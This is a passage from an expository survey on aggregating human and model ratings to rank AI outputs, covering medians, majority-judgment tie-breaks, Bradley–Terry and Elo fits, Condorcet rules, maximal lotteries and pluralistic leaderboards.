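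A few ratings can be enough to manipulate a system that uses the mean. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied ratings of AI agents on several blockchains under the shared ERC-8004 standard, and calculated how many extra top ratings would lift an agent's mean to 90. The typical agent needed only one, and between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer. Since one rating can hardly move a mean of hundreds of ratings, many of these agents must have had few ratings or a mean already close to 90. A median would most help agents with many ratings. It can do little for an agent with only one or two, because a newcomer with a few accounts can submit most of that agent's ratings.

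### Why raters can still tilt the choice of a winner

The median protects each score separately, but most evaluators also want to know which candidate is best. Rater 5 gives A a 4 and B a 5. A's median is also 4, so rater 5 is satisfied with A's score, but A is tied with B, which rater 5 prefers. The other six ratings of A are 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5, so rater 5 can put A's median anywhere from 3 to 4. If rater 5 gives A a 1, A's median falls to 3 and B wins alone.

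Rater 5 has made A's score less accurate by their own standard to get a winner they prefer. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes a rater judges A's score on its own. Once the rater compares A's score with B's, the rater's preferred score for A is any score below B's.

Balinski and Laraki prove that no grading rule of the kind they study can prevent this. They also prove that the median and other rules based on a fixed place in the order are the only ones that limit it in the following way. If a rater prefers the candidate with the lower score and can lower the rival's score, they cannot also raise their favourite's. With the mean, they can do both. Suppose a rater thinks A is better than B, but B has the higher median. The rater can pull B's median down only if they honestly rated B at or above it. Their honest rating of A is higher still, so it is already above A's median,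 and raising it further does not change A's median.

In the example, A and B tie whether the protocol uses medians or means. With medians, only Rater 5 can break the tie in favour of the output they prefer, whereas with means any of the seven raters can.

Moving the fixed votes does not remove the problem. With evenly spaced votes, B leads A by 3.86 to 3.29. Rater 1, who prefers A, can lower their rating of B from 4 to 1, which brings B's score down to 3.29 and ties it with A. Asking for rankings instead of scores does not remove the problem either. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) considers raters who want the published ranking to agree with their own on as many pairs as possible. It shows that with four or more candidates, no rule is strategyproof if it treats all raters alike and respects unanimous rankings.

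Ranking models gives raters another way to manipulate the result, because a model's overall score usually combines its scores on many prompts. Suppose a rater thinks a model deserves a 3 on one prompt and a 5 on another, an average of 4. The rater can set the median on the first prompt to 3 or 4, but can't change the median of 4 on the second. Honest ratings give the model an average of 3.5, but a false 4 on the first prompt raises it to the 4 the rater wants. So a protocol that averages medians over prompts is no longer strictly strategyproof, even for raters who care only about accuracy. Each rater can still move the median on each prompt only within the gap between two neighbouring ratings.

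*RoPoLL* (2026) recommends a version of the median for judges who score several criteria at once, and Kleine Buening and colleagues use medians in training from human feedback.

### What the median costs

If raters are honest and their errors follow a normal distribution, the median wastes some of the information they provide. Let the errors have variance σ². The mean of *n* ratings has variance σ²/*n*. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) derives the corresponding figure for the median from the number of ratings that fall below the true value. That share varies around one half with variance 1/(4*n*). Dividing by the square of *f*, the density of ratings at the true value, turns it into an error in the score:

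variance of the median ≈ 1/(4*n f*²) = πσ²/(2*n*) for normal errors.

In large groups, the variance of the median is π/2, or about 1.57, times that of the mean, so it takes about 57% more raters for the median to be as precise as the mean. The percentage is slightly lower in small groups. With an odd number of raters, it takes at least eleven for the median to be as precise as the mean of seven ratings.

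How much precision the median loses depends on how the errors are distributed. If most ratings are close to the true value and a few are far off, *f* is high for a given σ, and the median can be more precise than the mean. For errors that follow a double exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, the median of a large group needs half as many raters as the mean for the same precision. Ratings on a five-point scale fit neither distribution exactly, so an evaluator can measure the actual loss by repeatedly drawing small groups from existing ratings and comparing how much the median and the mean vary.

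When careless ratings are a bigger worry than strategic ones, the Hodges–Lehmann estimator is an alternative that needs fewer ratings than the median. It averages every pair of ratings and takes the median of those averages. Park and colleagues report that under normal errors it needs less than 5% more ratings than the mean in large groups. With seven raters, its more robust versions can withstand two bad ratings, while the median can withstand three. However, the estimator does not return the rating at a fixed position in the sorted list, so Balinski and Laraki's theorem implies that raters can sometimes gain by exaggerating.

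A second drawback is that the median ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose seven raters give output X scores of 5, 5, 5, 3, 2, 2 and 2, and the same raters, in the same order, give Y scores of 4, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1. Six of the seven think X is better, and X has the higher mean, at 3.43 against 2.71. But Y wins because its median is 4 and X's is 3.

LeGrand and Cytron describe a related danger, that almost half of the raters have no effect on the median. This may be acceptable for questions of taste, since the median resists exaggeration. It is harder to accept when the minority knows something that the majority does not. If four raters give a medical answer a 5 and three doctors who notice a dangerous error give it a 1, the median is 5. Using the third-lowest rating would give a score of 1, and the evenly spaced rule would give 3.29, so either is a better choice when only a few raters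 may notice a serious fault.

The median of an odd number of ratings is always one of the grades on the ballot, so coarse grades lead to ties in the published scores. Balinski and Laraki describe a 2006 trial at a wine competition near Bordeaux, where juries of up to five members graded 1,247 wines on a five-level scale. The judges avoided the extremes, and 97% of their grades fell on three levels, so hundreds of wines were bound to share the same median.

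## Breaking ties between candidates with the same median

If 64 outputs are graded on a five-grade scale, at least 13 must share a median, since five groups of 12 would hold only 60. Real grades bunch together far more than this minimum. In *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment*, Dery (2022) had university students grade each other's class presentations on a scale from Needs Improvement (1) to Outstanding (5). Of the 97 projects in ten sessions, 30 had a median of Outstanding, 55 had Very Good and 12 had Good. With the same spread, about 36 of the 64 outputs would tie at Very Good (4).

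The tie-break therefore determines much of the ranking when a protocol scores by medians. In the example with seven raters, outputs A and B both have a median of 4, so the winner depends on which tie-break the organiser chose.

### Majority judgment

Balinski and Laraki designed a tie-break for the median and call the complete procedure *majority judgment*. If two candidates have the same median, the organiser removes one copy of that grade from each candidate's list and takes the median of the remaining grades, repeating this until the medians differ.

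Sorted from lowest to highest, the ratings are:

- A: 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5
- B: 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5

Removing one 4 from each leaves A with 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and B with 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5. The lower middle grade is now 3 for A and 4 for B, so B wins.

*Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) describes the same procedure as reading each sorted list from the middle outward, first one step down, then one step up, and so on. The grades 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9 become 6, 5, 7, 2, 9. The organiser then compares these sequences one grade at a time, as a dictionary orders words by letter. A's sequence begins 4, 3 and B's begins 4, 4, so B wins on the second grade. Two candidates remain tied only if they received the same grades.

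A shortcut uses the candidate's median α, the share *p* of its ratings above the median and the share *q* below. As the organiser removes copies of the median, ratings from the larger share reach the middle first. If *p* is larger than *q*, the median rises and the candidate's score is α + *p*. Otherwise the median falls and the score is α − *q*. For A, *p* is 2/7 and *q* is 3/7, so the score is 3.57. For B, both shares are 2/7, so the score is 3.71.

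### Fabre's three alternatives

Majority judgment uses only the larger of the two shares, so a small change in the ratings can have a large effect. Suppose 100 raters grade outputs X and Y, and both have a median of 4. X has 30 ratings above the median and 29 below, while Y has 10 above and 5 below. X wins with 4.30 against 4.10. If one rater changes their rating of X from above the median to below it, X's score drops to 3.70 and Y wins.

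Fabre (2020), in *Tie-breaking the Highest Median*, proposes three rules that use both shares.

| Rule | Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority judgment | α + *p* if *p* > *q*, otherwise α − *q* | 3.57 | 3.71 |
| Typical judgment | α + *p* − *q* | 3.86 | 4 |
| Central judgment | α + ½(*p* − *q*)/(*p* + *q*) | 3.90 | 4 |
| Usual judgment | α + ½(*p* − *q*)/(1 − *p* − *q*) | 3.75 | 4 |

All four rules choose B, because three raters gave A less than a 4 and only two gave B less than a 4. The rules can disagree in other cases. The central judgment ignores how many raters gave the median grade, so a candidate with one rating above the median and none below gets the full extra half point, even if a hundred raters gave it exactly the median.

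The usual judgment can be interpreted by treating each 4 as an opinion somewhere between 3.5 and 4.5, and spreading A's two 4s evenly over that range. Three of A's seven ratings lie below the range, so the halfway point is half a rating into the two 4s. That is a quarter of the way through the range, at 3.75.

This also explains why the score never jumps. If a candidate's ratings worsen until half of them are below 4, the usual judgment gives it 3.5. Once the median drops to 3, half the ratings are above the new median, and the formula gives 3 + ½, again 3.5. In the example with 100 raters, the one changed rating moves X from 4.01 to 3.99, so Y wins both times with 4.03.

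Kemm (2023), in *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections*, prefers the original rule for choosing politicians. Kemm argues that Fabre's typical and central judgments reward candidates who avoid negative votes above all, which would discourage bold decisions in office. Training a model to rank higher under these rules might likewise make its answers bland. But Kemm accepts that the rules may be better for judging performances such as figure skating on a scale with more grades, and grading AI outputs is more like that than like an election.

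### A vote between the tied pair

The organiser could instead ask which of the two outputs more raters prefer. A wins that vote, as before, by 4 to 3.

The methods give different answers because they measure different things. Majority judgment and Fabre's rules use each output's grades as a separate list, regardless of which rater gave which grade. They favour B because fewer raters grade it below 4. The pairwise vote compares each rater's two grades and counts only which is higher. It favours A because more raters grade A above B.

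A majority vote can choose one candidate when the grades clearly favour the other. Suppose three raters give X a 5, a 3 and a 2, and give Y, in the same order, a 1, a 4 and a 3. Y wins the vote by 2 to 1. But sorted from highest to lowest, X's grades are 5, 3 and 2 and Y's are 4, 3 and 1, so X's grade is equal or higher in every position. Balinski and Laraki (2020), in *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting*, call this the domination paradox and conclude that majority rule may well err even between two candidates.

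Their conclusion depends on all raters meaning the same thing by each grade. If the first rater just uses more of the scale than the others do, the 1 for Y is weak evidence of Y's quality, and it is safer to rely on the vote. A pairwise tie-break therefore suits a group in which some raters are harsher than others, while the usual judgment suits raters who have trained on the same descriptions of each grade.

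### How one rater can change the outcome

Raters have a reason to exaggerate when the organiser breaks ties with *p* and *q*. Laslier (2018) points out in *The strange "Majority Judgment"* that anyone who prefers one of two tied candidates will want to rate it above the shared median and the other below.

Rater 4 honestly gives A a 3 and B a 2. If rater 4 raises A to 5, A has three ratings above the median and two below, and its majority judgment score rises from 3.57 to 4.43. B stays at 3.71, so A wins. Rater 4 likes C best, but no false report from rater 4 alone can make C win, so a win for A is the best result available. Majority judgment is therefore not strategyproof when raters care who wins, although Kemm describes it as strategyproof.

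The same false rating also puts A ahead under each of Fabre's rules. Under majority judgment, rater 1 or rater 2 could also make A win by moving B from 4 to 3, whereas under Fabre's rules raters 1, 2 and 3 can each achieve at most a tie. This fits the fact that Fabre's rules respond less abruptly to a single rating, but one small example is not enough to show that they are generally harder to manipulate.

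Exaggeration may also spread. *On Balinski & Laraki's "majority judgment" median-based range-like voting scheme*, a page from the Center for Range Voting, which campaigns for scoring by averages, considers a close race between two candidates with different medians. About half of the voters can't gain by exaggerating, but they don't lose by it either, so a voter who doesn't know which half they are in may as well exaggerate. As more voters do so, the medians move and other voters have a reason to exaggerate too.

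In a vote between two fixed finalists, raters do best by voting honestly, because a vote for the one they like less can only help that one win. But raters can still influence who reaches the vote. Rater 5 can still make B win by giving A a 1, as before, because that takes A out of the tie. Always holding a vote between the top two candidates would not solve this, because the false rating also drops A behind C under all four rules. B then faces C instead and wins by 4 to 2.

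### Three or more tied candidates

If several candidates share the top median, the organiser can compare every pair and look for a *Condorcet winner*, a candidate that beats each of the others in a majority vote. Thirteen tied candidates form 78 pairs, which is a lot of work if raters have to judge each pair afresh. If every rater has already scored every candidate, the organiser can work out the votes from the scores, although a rater who gave two candidates the same score has no vote on that pair.

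Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner because the majorities form a cycle, a particular risk among candidates as closely matched as these.

A single rater can create a cycle. Suppose rater 5, who likes B best, falsely raises C's score from 3 to 5. C's median then rises to 4, so all three outputs tie. If we use the scores to count pairwise votes, A beats B by 4 to 3, B beats C by 3 to 2 with two equal scores, and C now beats A by 4 to 3. With honest scores, A would have beaten both B and C.

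An organiser could resolve this cycle in several ways:

- Copeland's rule counts how many contests each candidate wins. Each output wins one, so they remain tied.
- The *Borda count* adds up each candidate's votes across all its contests. A has 7 and the others have 6, so A wins. But if an equal score counts as half a vote for each side, all three have 7.
- Majority judgment chooses B, which is the result rater 5 wanted. The usual judgment leaves B and C tied at 4.

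An organiser who chooses among these methods after the ballots are in can effectively pick the winner. The organiser should therefore publish the whole sequence of tie-breaks, including how to count equal scores, before rating starts.

The last step in that sequence has to be arbitrary. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) proves that every reasonable rule that always produces a strict order consists of a principled part followed by an arbitrary one. Suppose there are only two raters, and one gives X a 5 and Y a 4 while the other gives X a 4 and Y a 5. Swapping the names of the outputs would produce the same pair of ballots, so the ballots give no reason to prefer either output. The organiser can publish a tie or draw lots. Alphabetical order is a poor choice if submitters name their own models.

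### Objections to choosing by the median

Critics of majority judgment mostly object to the median itself, and some of their examples don't involve a tie-break. Laslier's example, in which 101 voters give two candidates grades out of 20, is a more extreme version of the earlier case where the median result went against six of seven raters.

| Voters | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
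| 50 | 20 | 11 |
| 50 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |

The second candidate wins with a median of 10 against 9, although 100 of the 101 voters prefer the first. Something similar could happen with AI outputs if half the raters are lenient and half are harsh.

Balinski and Laraki reply that not always choosing the majority's favourite is a good property of their rule, because of the domination paradox. That reply is weak here, because when both lists of grades are sorted, the first candidate is ahead at every place but one. The majority's preference is also stronger, at 9 points or more against the minority's single point.

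Coarser grades work better. If we divide Laslier's scale into five equal bands, 9, 10 and 11 all become a 3. Both candidates then have a median of 3, and the first wins under every tie-break in this section. Coarse grades cause more ties, but that is an advantage here because the tie-break uses ratings that the median does not reflect.

Laslier also objects that the median favours candidates who please the most easily satisfied half of the voters. In his example, voters lie along a political line from 0 to 1, with 49% spread evenly over the left half and 51% over the right. Voters prefer candidates closer to them. A candidate at about 0.51 would beat any other in a majority vote, but a candidate at about 0.75, in the middle of the right-hand group, gets the best median.

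These two medians are nearly equal, however. Half of the voters are within 0.245 of the candidate at 0.75, and half are within 0.250 of the one near the centre. With five grades, the two would probably tie, and a pairwise vote would choose the centrist. The objection is therefore most serious for fine scales, or for protocols that never compare the leading candidates directly.

A further objection is the *no-show paradox*, in which an extra sincere ballot hurts the candidate it favours. Laslier describes eleven friends choosing between two restaurants on a seven-grade scale. Before the last two arrive, the first restaurant has a median of Quite Good and the second has Acceptable. The latecomers rate the first Excellent and the second Very Good. The first restaurant's median stays the same because several people had rated it Quite Good. But nobody had rated the second restaurant Quite Good,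 so its median jumps two grades to Good and it wins, even though the latecomers preferred the first restaurant, which would have won without their ballots.

Ballots that express no preference can have the same effect. If the latecomers rate both restaurants Excellent, the second wins, and if they rate both Acceptable, the first wins. A model judge that gives nearly everything a 5 could therefore decide which of two outputs comes first.

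The Center for Range Voting's page gives a similar example with blank ballots. Three voters give one candidate scores of 1, 6 and 9 and another scores of 2, 5 and 9, so the first wins with a median of 6 against 5. Counting a blank fourth ballot as 0 for both candidates lowers the medians to 1 and 2, and the second wins. If a model judge fails to return a readable grade, the evaluator should repeat the call or leave out that judge's ratings of both candidates, because recording the failure as the lowest grade could change the winner.

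Balinski and Laraki answer that the no-show paradox is possible in theory but practically impossible. Their answer is about elections and is less reassuring for small groups of raters. A jump like the second restaurant's requires a gap in the grades next to the median, and gaps are more likely with nine ratings than with thousands.

They also prove that the paradox cannot occur with three grades. Kemm gives a short version of the proof, in which the grades are positive, neutral and negative. A candidate's score is its number of positive grades if it has more positives than negatives, and minus its number of negative grades otherwise. Suppose A is ahead of B and one more rater arrives who prefers A. That rater must give A a positive or neutral grade, which can't lower A's score, and B a neutral or negative grade, which can't raise B's score, so A stays ahead.

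With three grades, the median also overrides a nearly unanimous preference less often. Kemm describes 21 pupils choosing between a high ropes course and a zoo on a four-grade scale. All but one prefer the ropes course, but the zoo has the better median. When Kemm merges the two middle grades, the medians are equal and the tie-break chooses the ropes course. But with three grades, at least 22 of 64 outputs would share a median, so the tie-break would matter even more.

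### Results from classrooms and reasoning models

Dery built a pairwise tie-break into a phone app for rating class presentations. After each presentation, students graded it from 1 to 5. If a student had already given another presentation the same grade, the app asked which of the two was better, and kept asking until it had found the new presentation's place among those with that grade. Each student's answers therefore formed a complete ranking with no cycles. The app grouped presentations by median and ordered each group by Borda count or Copeland's rule.

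Dery analysed the responses of 244 students, who each judged 8 to 12 projects. They answered an average of 6.5 to 14.6 comparison questions per session, 62% to 77% fewer than if the app had asked about every pair. To see how the method worked with fewer raters, Dery repeatedly drew groups of 2 to 20 students from each session. The version with the Borda count left significantly fewer ties than majority judgment, Fabre's three rules or the mean. The version with Copeland's rule did almost as well, and its advantage was statistically significant over every rule except the usual judgment.

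Fewer ties do not necessarily mean a more accurate ranking. Students could not call two projects equally good, so some of their answers may have been guesses. Dery had no independent measure of quality to check the rankings against, and assumed that students compared projects honestly even though they were judging their classmates.

On average, any two of the methods disagreed about the order of at most 4% of pairs of candidates. Majority judgment disagreed with the usual judgment on 0.8% of pairs and with the Borda version on 2.8%. For most of a ranking, then, an evaluator can use whichever rule is easiest to explain. The choice matters more at the top, where one reversed pair can change the winner.

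Tie-breaking matters even more when the grades are simply pass or fail, as in tests of mathematical reasoning. If we count each attempt at a problem as a 1 or a 0, a model's median shows only whether it solved more than half, so every model falls into one of two groups. Within the upper group, *p* is zero and *q* is the share of failures. Majority judgment, the typical judgment and the usual judgment then all rank these models by accuracy, as the mean does. The central judgment is unsuitable for pass-or-fail tests because it gives every model in this group with at least one failure the same score, since (0 − *q*)/(0 + *q*) is always −1.

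In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues compared 72 ranking methods on such data. They gave 20 reasoning models 30 problems from each of four mathematics competitions and recorded 80 attempts at every problem. For the voting rules, they treated each problem as a voter that ranks the models. When they included all the attempts, the methods' rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 with the ranking by accuracy, depending on the competition, and 19 to 34 methods reproduced that ranking exactly.

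Some of the largest departures came from voting rules based on pairwise contests, including minimax, which picks the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, and Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with low Borda counts. The lowest correlation for any method was between 0.68 and 0.79, depending on the competition. Hariri and colleagues used accuracy as their standard, and pairwise rules measure something else, so these results do not prove that the rules are wrong.

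They also tested how well each method worked with only one attempt per problem. With the four competitions combined, a version of Nanson's rule came closest to reproducing its own ranking from all 80 attempts, with a correlation of 0.89. But its correlation with the full accuracy ranking was only 0.81, compared with 0.87 for simple average accuracy. An evaluator who picks a tie-break for its consistency may therefore get a less accurate ranking.

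## Turning pairwise votes into a ranking

On a platform such as Arena, a visitor may vote only once, and some pairs of models are compared far more often than others. A model's share of wins therefore depends partly on which models it was compared with. Platforms usually correct for this with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of every candidate at once.

### The Bradley–Terry model and Elo scores

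The model assumes that the chance of a vote for *i* over *j* depends only on the gap between their strengths, *sᵢ* and *sⱼ*:

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*sᵢ*) / (exp(*sᵢ*) + exp(*sⱼ*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*sⱼ* − *sᵢ*)).

A gap of zero gives a 50% chance, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. To fit the model, software searches for the strengths that make the observed votes as probable as possible. If *wᵢⱼ* is the number of votes for *i* over *j*, this *maximum-likelihood fit* maximises

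Σ *wᵢⱼ* log *P*(*i* beats *j*)

over all pairs, taken in both directions. Only gaps matter, so the evaluator can set one candidate's strength to zero. A candidate that wins every vote would get an infinite strength, which a small penalty on large strengths prevents.

Elo scores, which come from chess, use the same curve on a different scale:

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*rⱼ* − *rᵢ*)/400)).

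One unit of Bradley–Terry strength is about 174 Elo points. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. Arena's top model scored 58% against the model in twentieth place, which corresponds to a lead of only 56 points. The original Elo system adjusts two players' ratings after each game, so the order of the games affects the result. The maximum-likelihood fit uses all the votes together.

Arena also has to correct for drawing some pairs of models more often than others. The fit divides each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair, as Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*. A vote on a pair drawn twice as often counts half as much, so all pairs have about equal influence. Arena now also calculates a margin of error for each model's strength and shows models as tied when these margins overlap.

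### Why the fit follows the Borda count

With the best-fitting strengths, each candidate's actual number of wins equals the number that the model predicts. Suppose every pair has the same number of votes, *n*. Then for each candidate *i*,

wins of *i* + *n*/2 = *n* Σ 1 / (1 + exp(*sⱼ* − *sᵢ*)),

where the sum runs over all candidates *j*, including *i* itself, which contributes the extra *n*/2. The right-hand side rises with *sᵢ* and otherwise has the same form for every candidate. A candidate with more wins must therefore have a higher strength, so the fit ranks candidates by total wins, which is the Borda count.

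*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for unlimited votes on uniformly random pairs. The proof does not assume that votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, so it holds even when raters disagree or apply different criteria.

In the example with seven raters, A has 8 wins, B has 7.5 and C has 5.5, counting rater 3's tie between B and C as half a win for each. Suppose C's submitter enters two clones of C, and every rater judges the clones and C equally good. A gains 4 wins against each clone and B gains 4.5, the same as they each have against C.

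| Output | Wins | Elo lead over C | Wins with two clones of C | Elo lead over C with clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 84 | 16 | 71 |
| B | 7.5 | 67 | 16.5 | 81 |
| C | 5.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |

B now ranks first, although no rater has changed their mind and A still beats every other output in a majority vote. The clones give more weight to performance against C, where B does better than A.

Hays and colleagues' proof that such changes fade as votes accumulate does not apply here, because these votes don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, A's narrow win over B and B's clearer win over C would imply that A beats C by a wider margin than either, but A beats C only 4 to 3. More votes in the same proportions would leave B ahead.

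Clones can also distort the predicted win rates. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes three players. The first beats the second 55% of the time and the third 90% of the time, and the second beats the third 52% of the time. With ten copies of the second player in the pool, Elo predicts that the first will beat the third only 63% of the time.

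Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. Rater 5 prefers B to A and A to C. If rater 5 falsely votes for C over A, A's total falls to 7 and B wins with 7.5.

Votes also do not record how much a difference matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, while the few who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it. A ranking fitted to these users' votes favours the answers that leave it out. They prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average benefit using comparisons alone, however many there are.

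They also measured what happens when raters apply different criteria. In their data, raters judged half the pairs of chatbot replies on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They used the fit to train models that score replies, then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the harmlessness votes scored the harmful reply above a safe one in 4% of cases. The model trained on all the votes did so in 25%, probably because a harmful reply that answers the question can look more helpful than a refusal.

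### Rules that put majority winners first

An evaluator can avoid the Bradley–Terry model by treating the comparisons as an election. Lanctot and colleagues compare voting rules by whether they rank a Condorcet winner first when there is one, keep the other candidates in the same order when clones are added, and satisfy *population consistency*. A rule is population consistent if a candidate who wins in each of two separate groups of voters also wins when the groups are combined.

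| Rule | Method | Condorcet winner first | Resists clones | Population consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Counts total wins | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Counts opponents beaten | Yes | No | No |
| Kemeny–Young | Finds the order that agrees with the most votes | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Accepts majority results from the widest margin down, skipping any that would complete a cycle | Yes | Yes | No |
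| Schulze | Compares chains of majority wins, each as strong as its weakest link | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lottery | Assigns each candidate a probability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All the rules except the Borda count keep A first in the example with clones. But no deterministic rule can have both the first and third properties. An evaluator who uses ranked pairs may therefore find that a model comes first on coding prompts and on writing prompts separately, but not on the two combined. Kemeny–Young is also slow in its simplest form, which tries every possible order of the models, because 20 models can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways.

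Lanctot and colleagues applied Copeland, ranked pairs, Schulze and a version of the maximal lottery to 33,000 Arena conversations involving 20 models. All four rules put the same six models at the top in the same order, with GPT-4 first. The rankings also mostly agreed with Arena's Elo scores.

The choice of ranking method made more difference in their data from Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. They ranked players on about 28,000 games and tested how well each ranking predicted the results of 3,000 others. Copeland's rule predicted better than Elo, and the Borda count predicted worse. Elo and Borda could differ because they are equivalent when all players have met equally often, and these players had not.

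In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models rank one another's answers and combined the rankings question by question. On one set of general questions, the Kemeny–Young rankings had an average correlation of 0.37 with Arena's ranking, compared with 0.30 for the Borda count and 0.31 for the best single judge. But the correlations varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Arena's ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry fit, so agreement with it cannot show that a rule corrects that fit's faults.

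### Maximal lotteries

A *maximal lottery* gives each candidate a probability instead of a place. Let *Mᵢⱼ* be the margin by which *i* beats *j*, as a share of their votes, so that a 60–40 win is a margin of 0.2. The probabilities *pᵢ* must satisfy

Σ *pᵢ* *Mᵢⱼ* ≥ 0 for every candidate *j*.

A candidate drawn with these probabilities wins at least half of its votes, on average, against any fixed opponent. The probabilities are the equilibrium of the game that Christiano used to make sense of circular preferences. This equilibrium always exists, and a computer can find it quickly even for many candidates.

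With honest votes, the lottery picks A with probability 1, with or without the clones. If rater 5 falsely votes for C over A, the majorities form a cycle in which A beats B by one vote, B beats C by two, and C beats A by one. The lottery then picks A with probability ½ and B and C with probability ¼ each. Rater 5 has raised B's chances, but also those of C, which they like least. The false vote therefore helps rater 5 only if they prefer B to A by more than they prefer A to C. Under the Borda count, the same false vote makes B win outright.

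Lotteries don't produce a full ranking, so Lanctot and colleagues repeat the procedure. They put every candidate with a positive probability in the top group, remove that group, and calculate a new lottery for the rest. On the Arena data, they found a cycle among three weaker models that the other rules had placed in a strict order. But two of the three majorities in the cycle had margins of only two votes, so the cycle may have been due to chance.

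Repeating the lottery can also give a small probability a large effect on a model's rank. Koala-13B came tenth under Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze but seventh under the repeated lottery. Its probability in its round was only 0.3%, but any positive probability places a model above all those left for later rounds.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more serious weakness: a slight change in who votes can change the lottery sharply. In its example, English-speaking voters prefer model 1 to model 2, model 1 to model 3 and model 2 to model 3, each by 80 to 20. Spanish-speaking voters agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, also by 80 to 20. If 51% of the votes are in English, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. At 49%, the majority preferences form a cycle, and models 1 and 3 get 49.5% each.

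### Lotteries that allow for different groups

Khalaf and colleagues propose a *robust lottery*, which protects the group of voters that it serves worst. The evaluator calculates a separate table of margins *M*⁽ᵏ⁾ for each group *k* and chooses how far the mix of groups might differ from the mix in the data. The robust lottery is the set of probabilities *p* that maximises

the minimum, over all allowed mixes *w* and all opponents *j*, of Σ *wₖ* *pᵢ* *M*⁽ᵏ⁾*ᵢⱼ*.

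If the evaluator allows no change in the mix, the result is the ordinary maximal lottery. If the evaluator allows any mix, the result depends on the worst case in any single group. The evaluator can add other conditions, such as a limit on the average cost of running the chosen models.

Adding a clone that does no better than the original against any opponent leaves the other models' probabilities unchanged. This guarantee does not cover the lottery-ticket effect, because a clone that gets lucky votes will appear to do better than the original.

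Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on Arena votes from April to July 2025, grouped by prompt language. The ordinary maximal lottery gave all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery gave 36% to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30% to DeepSeek R1, 27% to an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and 7% to Claude Opus 4. In an earlier version of the paper, Khalaf and colleagues list how often each lottery won against its toughest opponent in each language.

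| Prompt language | Votes | Maximal lottery | Robust lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26,172 | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| Polish | 4,842 | 47.8% | 43.9% |
| Russian | 3,530 | 28.6% | 43.9% |
| Chinese | 2,565 | 33.3% | 43.9% |

The robust lottery loses about four percentage points in English and Polish but gains 15 in Russian and 11 in Chinese. However, the gains are based on few votes. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so each pair has on average about 14 votes in Russian and 10 in Chinese. With so few votes per pair, whichever of a model's 22 opponents looks toughest will often be weaker than it looks. For one of the pairs whose results differed most between languages, the Chinese result came from five votes.

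Khalaf and colleagues partly address this by testing the lotteries on votes they had set aside. The robust lotteries still did better for the worst-served group. Their overall win rate was about two points lower than on the votes used to calculate them, while the ordinary lottery's was six points lower. But the method can only protect groups the evaluator can identify, and language was the only label available in the Arena data.

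### Pluralistic leaderboards

Haghtalab and colleagues want a ranking that represents large groups of users even if nobody has labelled those groups. They use two imaginary populations that rank six models, *a* to *f*, to show what pairwise totals miss.

| Population | Share of users | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | *abcdef* |
| 1 | 40% | *fedcba* |
| 2 | 10% each | *abcfde*, *cbdfea*, *cdafbe*, *aebfdc*, *bedfac*, *adefcb*, *adefbc*, *bcefad*, *bcefda*, *acdfeb* |

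In both populations, the model earlier in the alphabet wins every pairwise vote by 60 to 40, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models from *a* to *f*. If users try only the top three, 40% of the first population try only the three models they like least, while everyone in the second population finds their favourite.

The Condorcet rules and maximal lotteries also use only the pairwise totals, so they can't distinguish the two populations either. To distinguish them, a platform needs several votes from each user, which show whether the people who prefer *f* to *a* also prefer it to *b* and *c*.

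Haghtalab and colleagues define the top *k* places as *locally stable* if, for every model outside them, at most 1/*k* of users prefer that model to all *k* models inside. In the first population, *a*, *b* and *c* fail this test because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer *f* to all three. Moving *f* up to second place makes the ranking stable at every cutoff, because every user then has either their favourite or *f* near the top.

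One method first chooses a small set of models that suits many users. It then leaves out the users this set serves well, chooses more models for the rest, and repeats. To check whether a set serves a user well, the platform collects comparisons between models in the set and models from randomly drawn alternatives. To produce a full ranking, the method selects sets of increasing size and lists their models one set after another.

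The number of comparisons each user must make grows roughly in proportion to *k*, but Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the share of users who prefer any one outside model to the whole chosen set is at most about 16/*k*. For a full ranking, the best version of the bound is about 64/*k*. That is 100% or more for the first 64 places, so the bound guarantees nothing there, and the evidence for using the method on a typical leaderboard comes from experiments.

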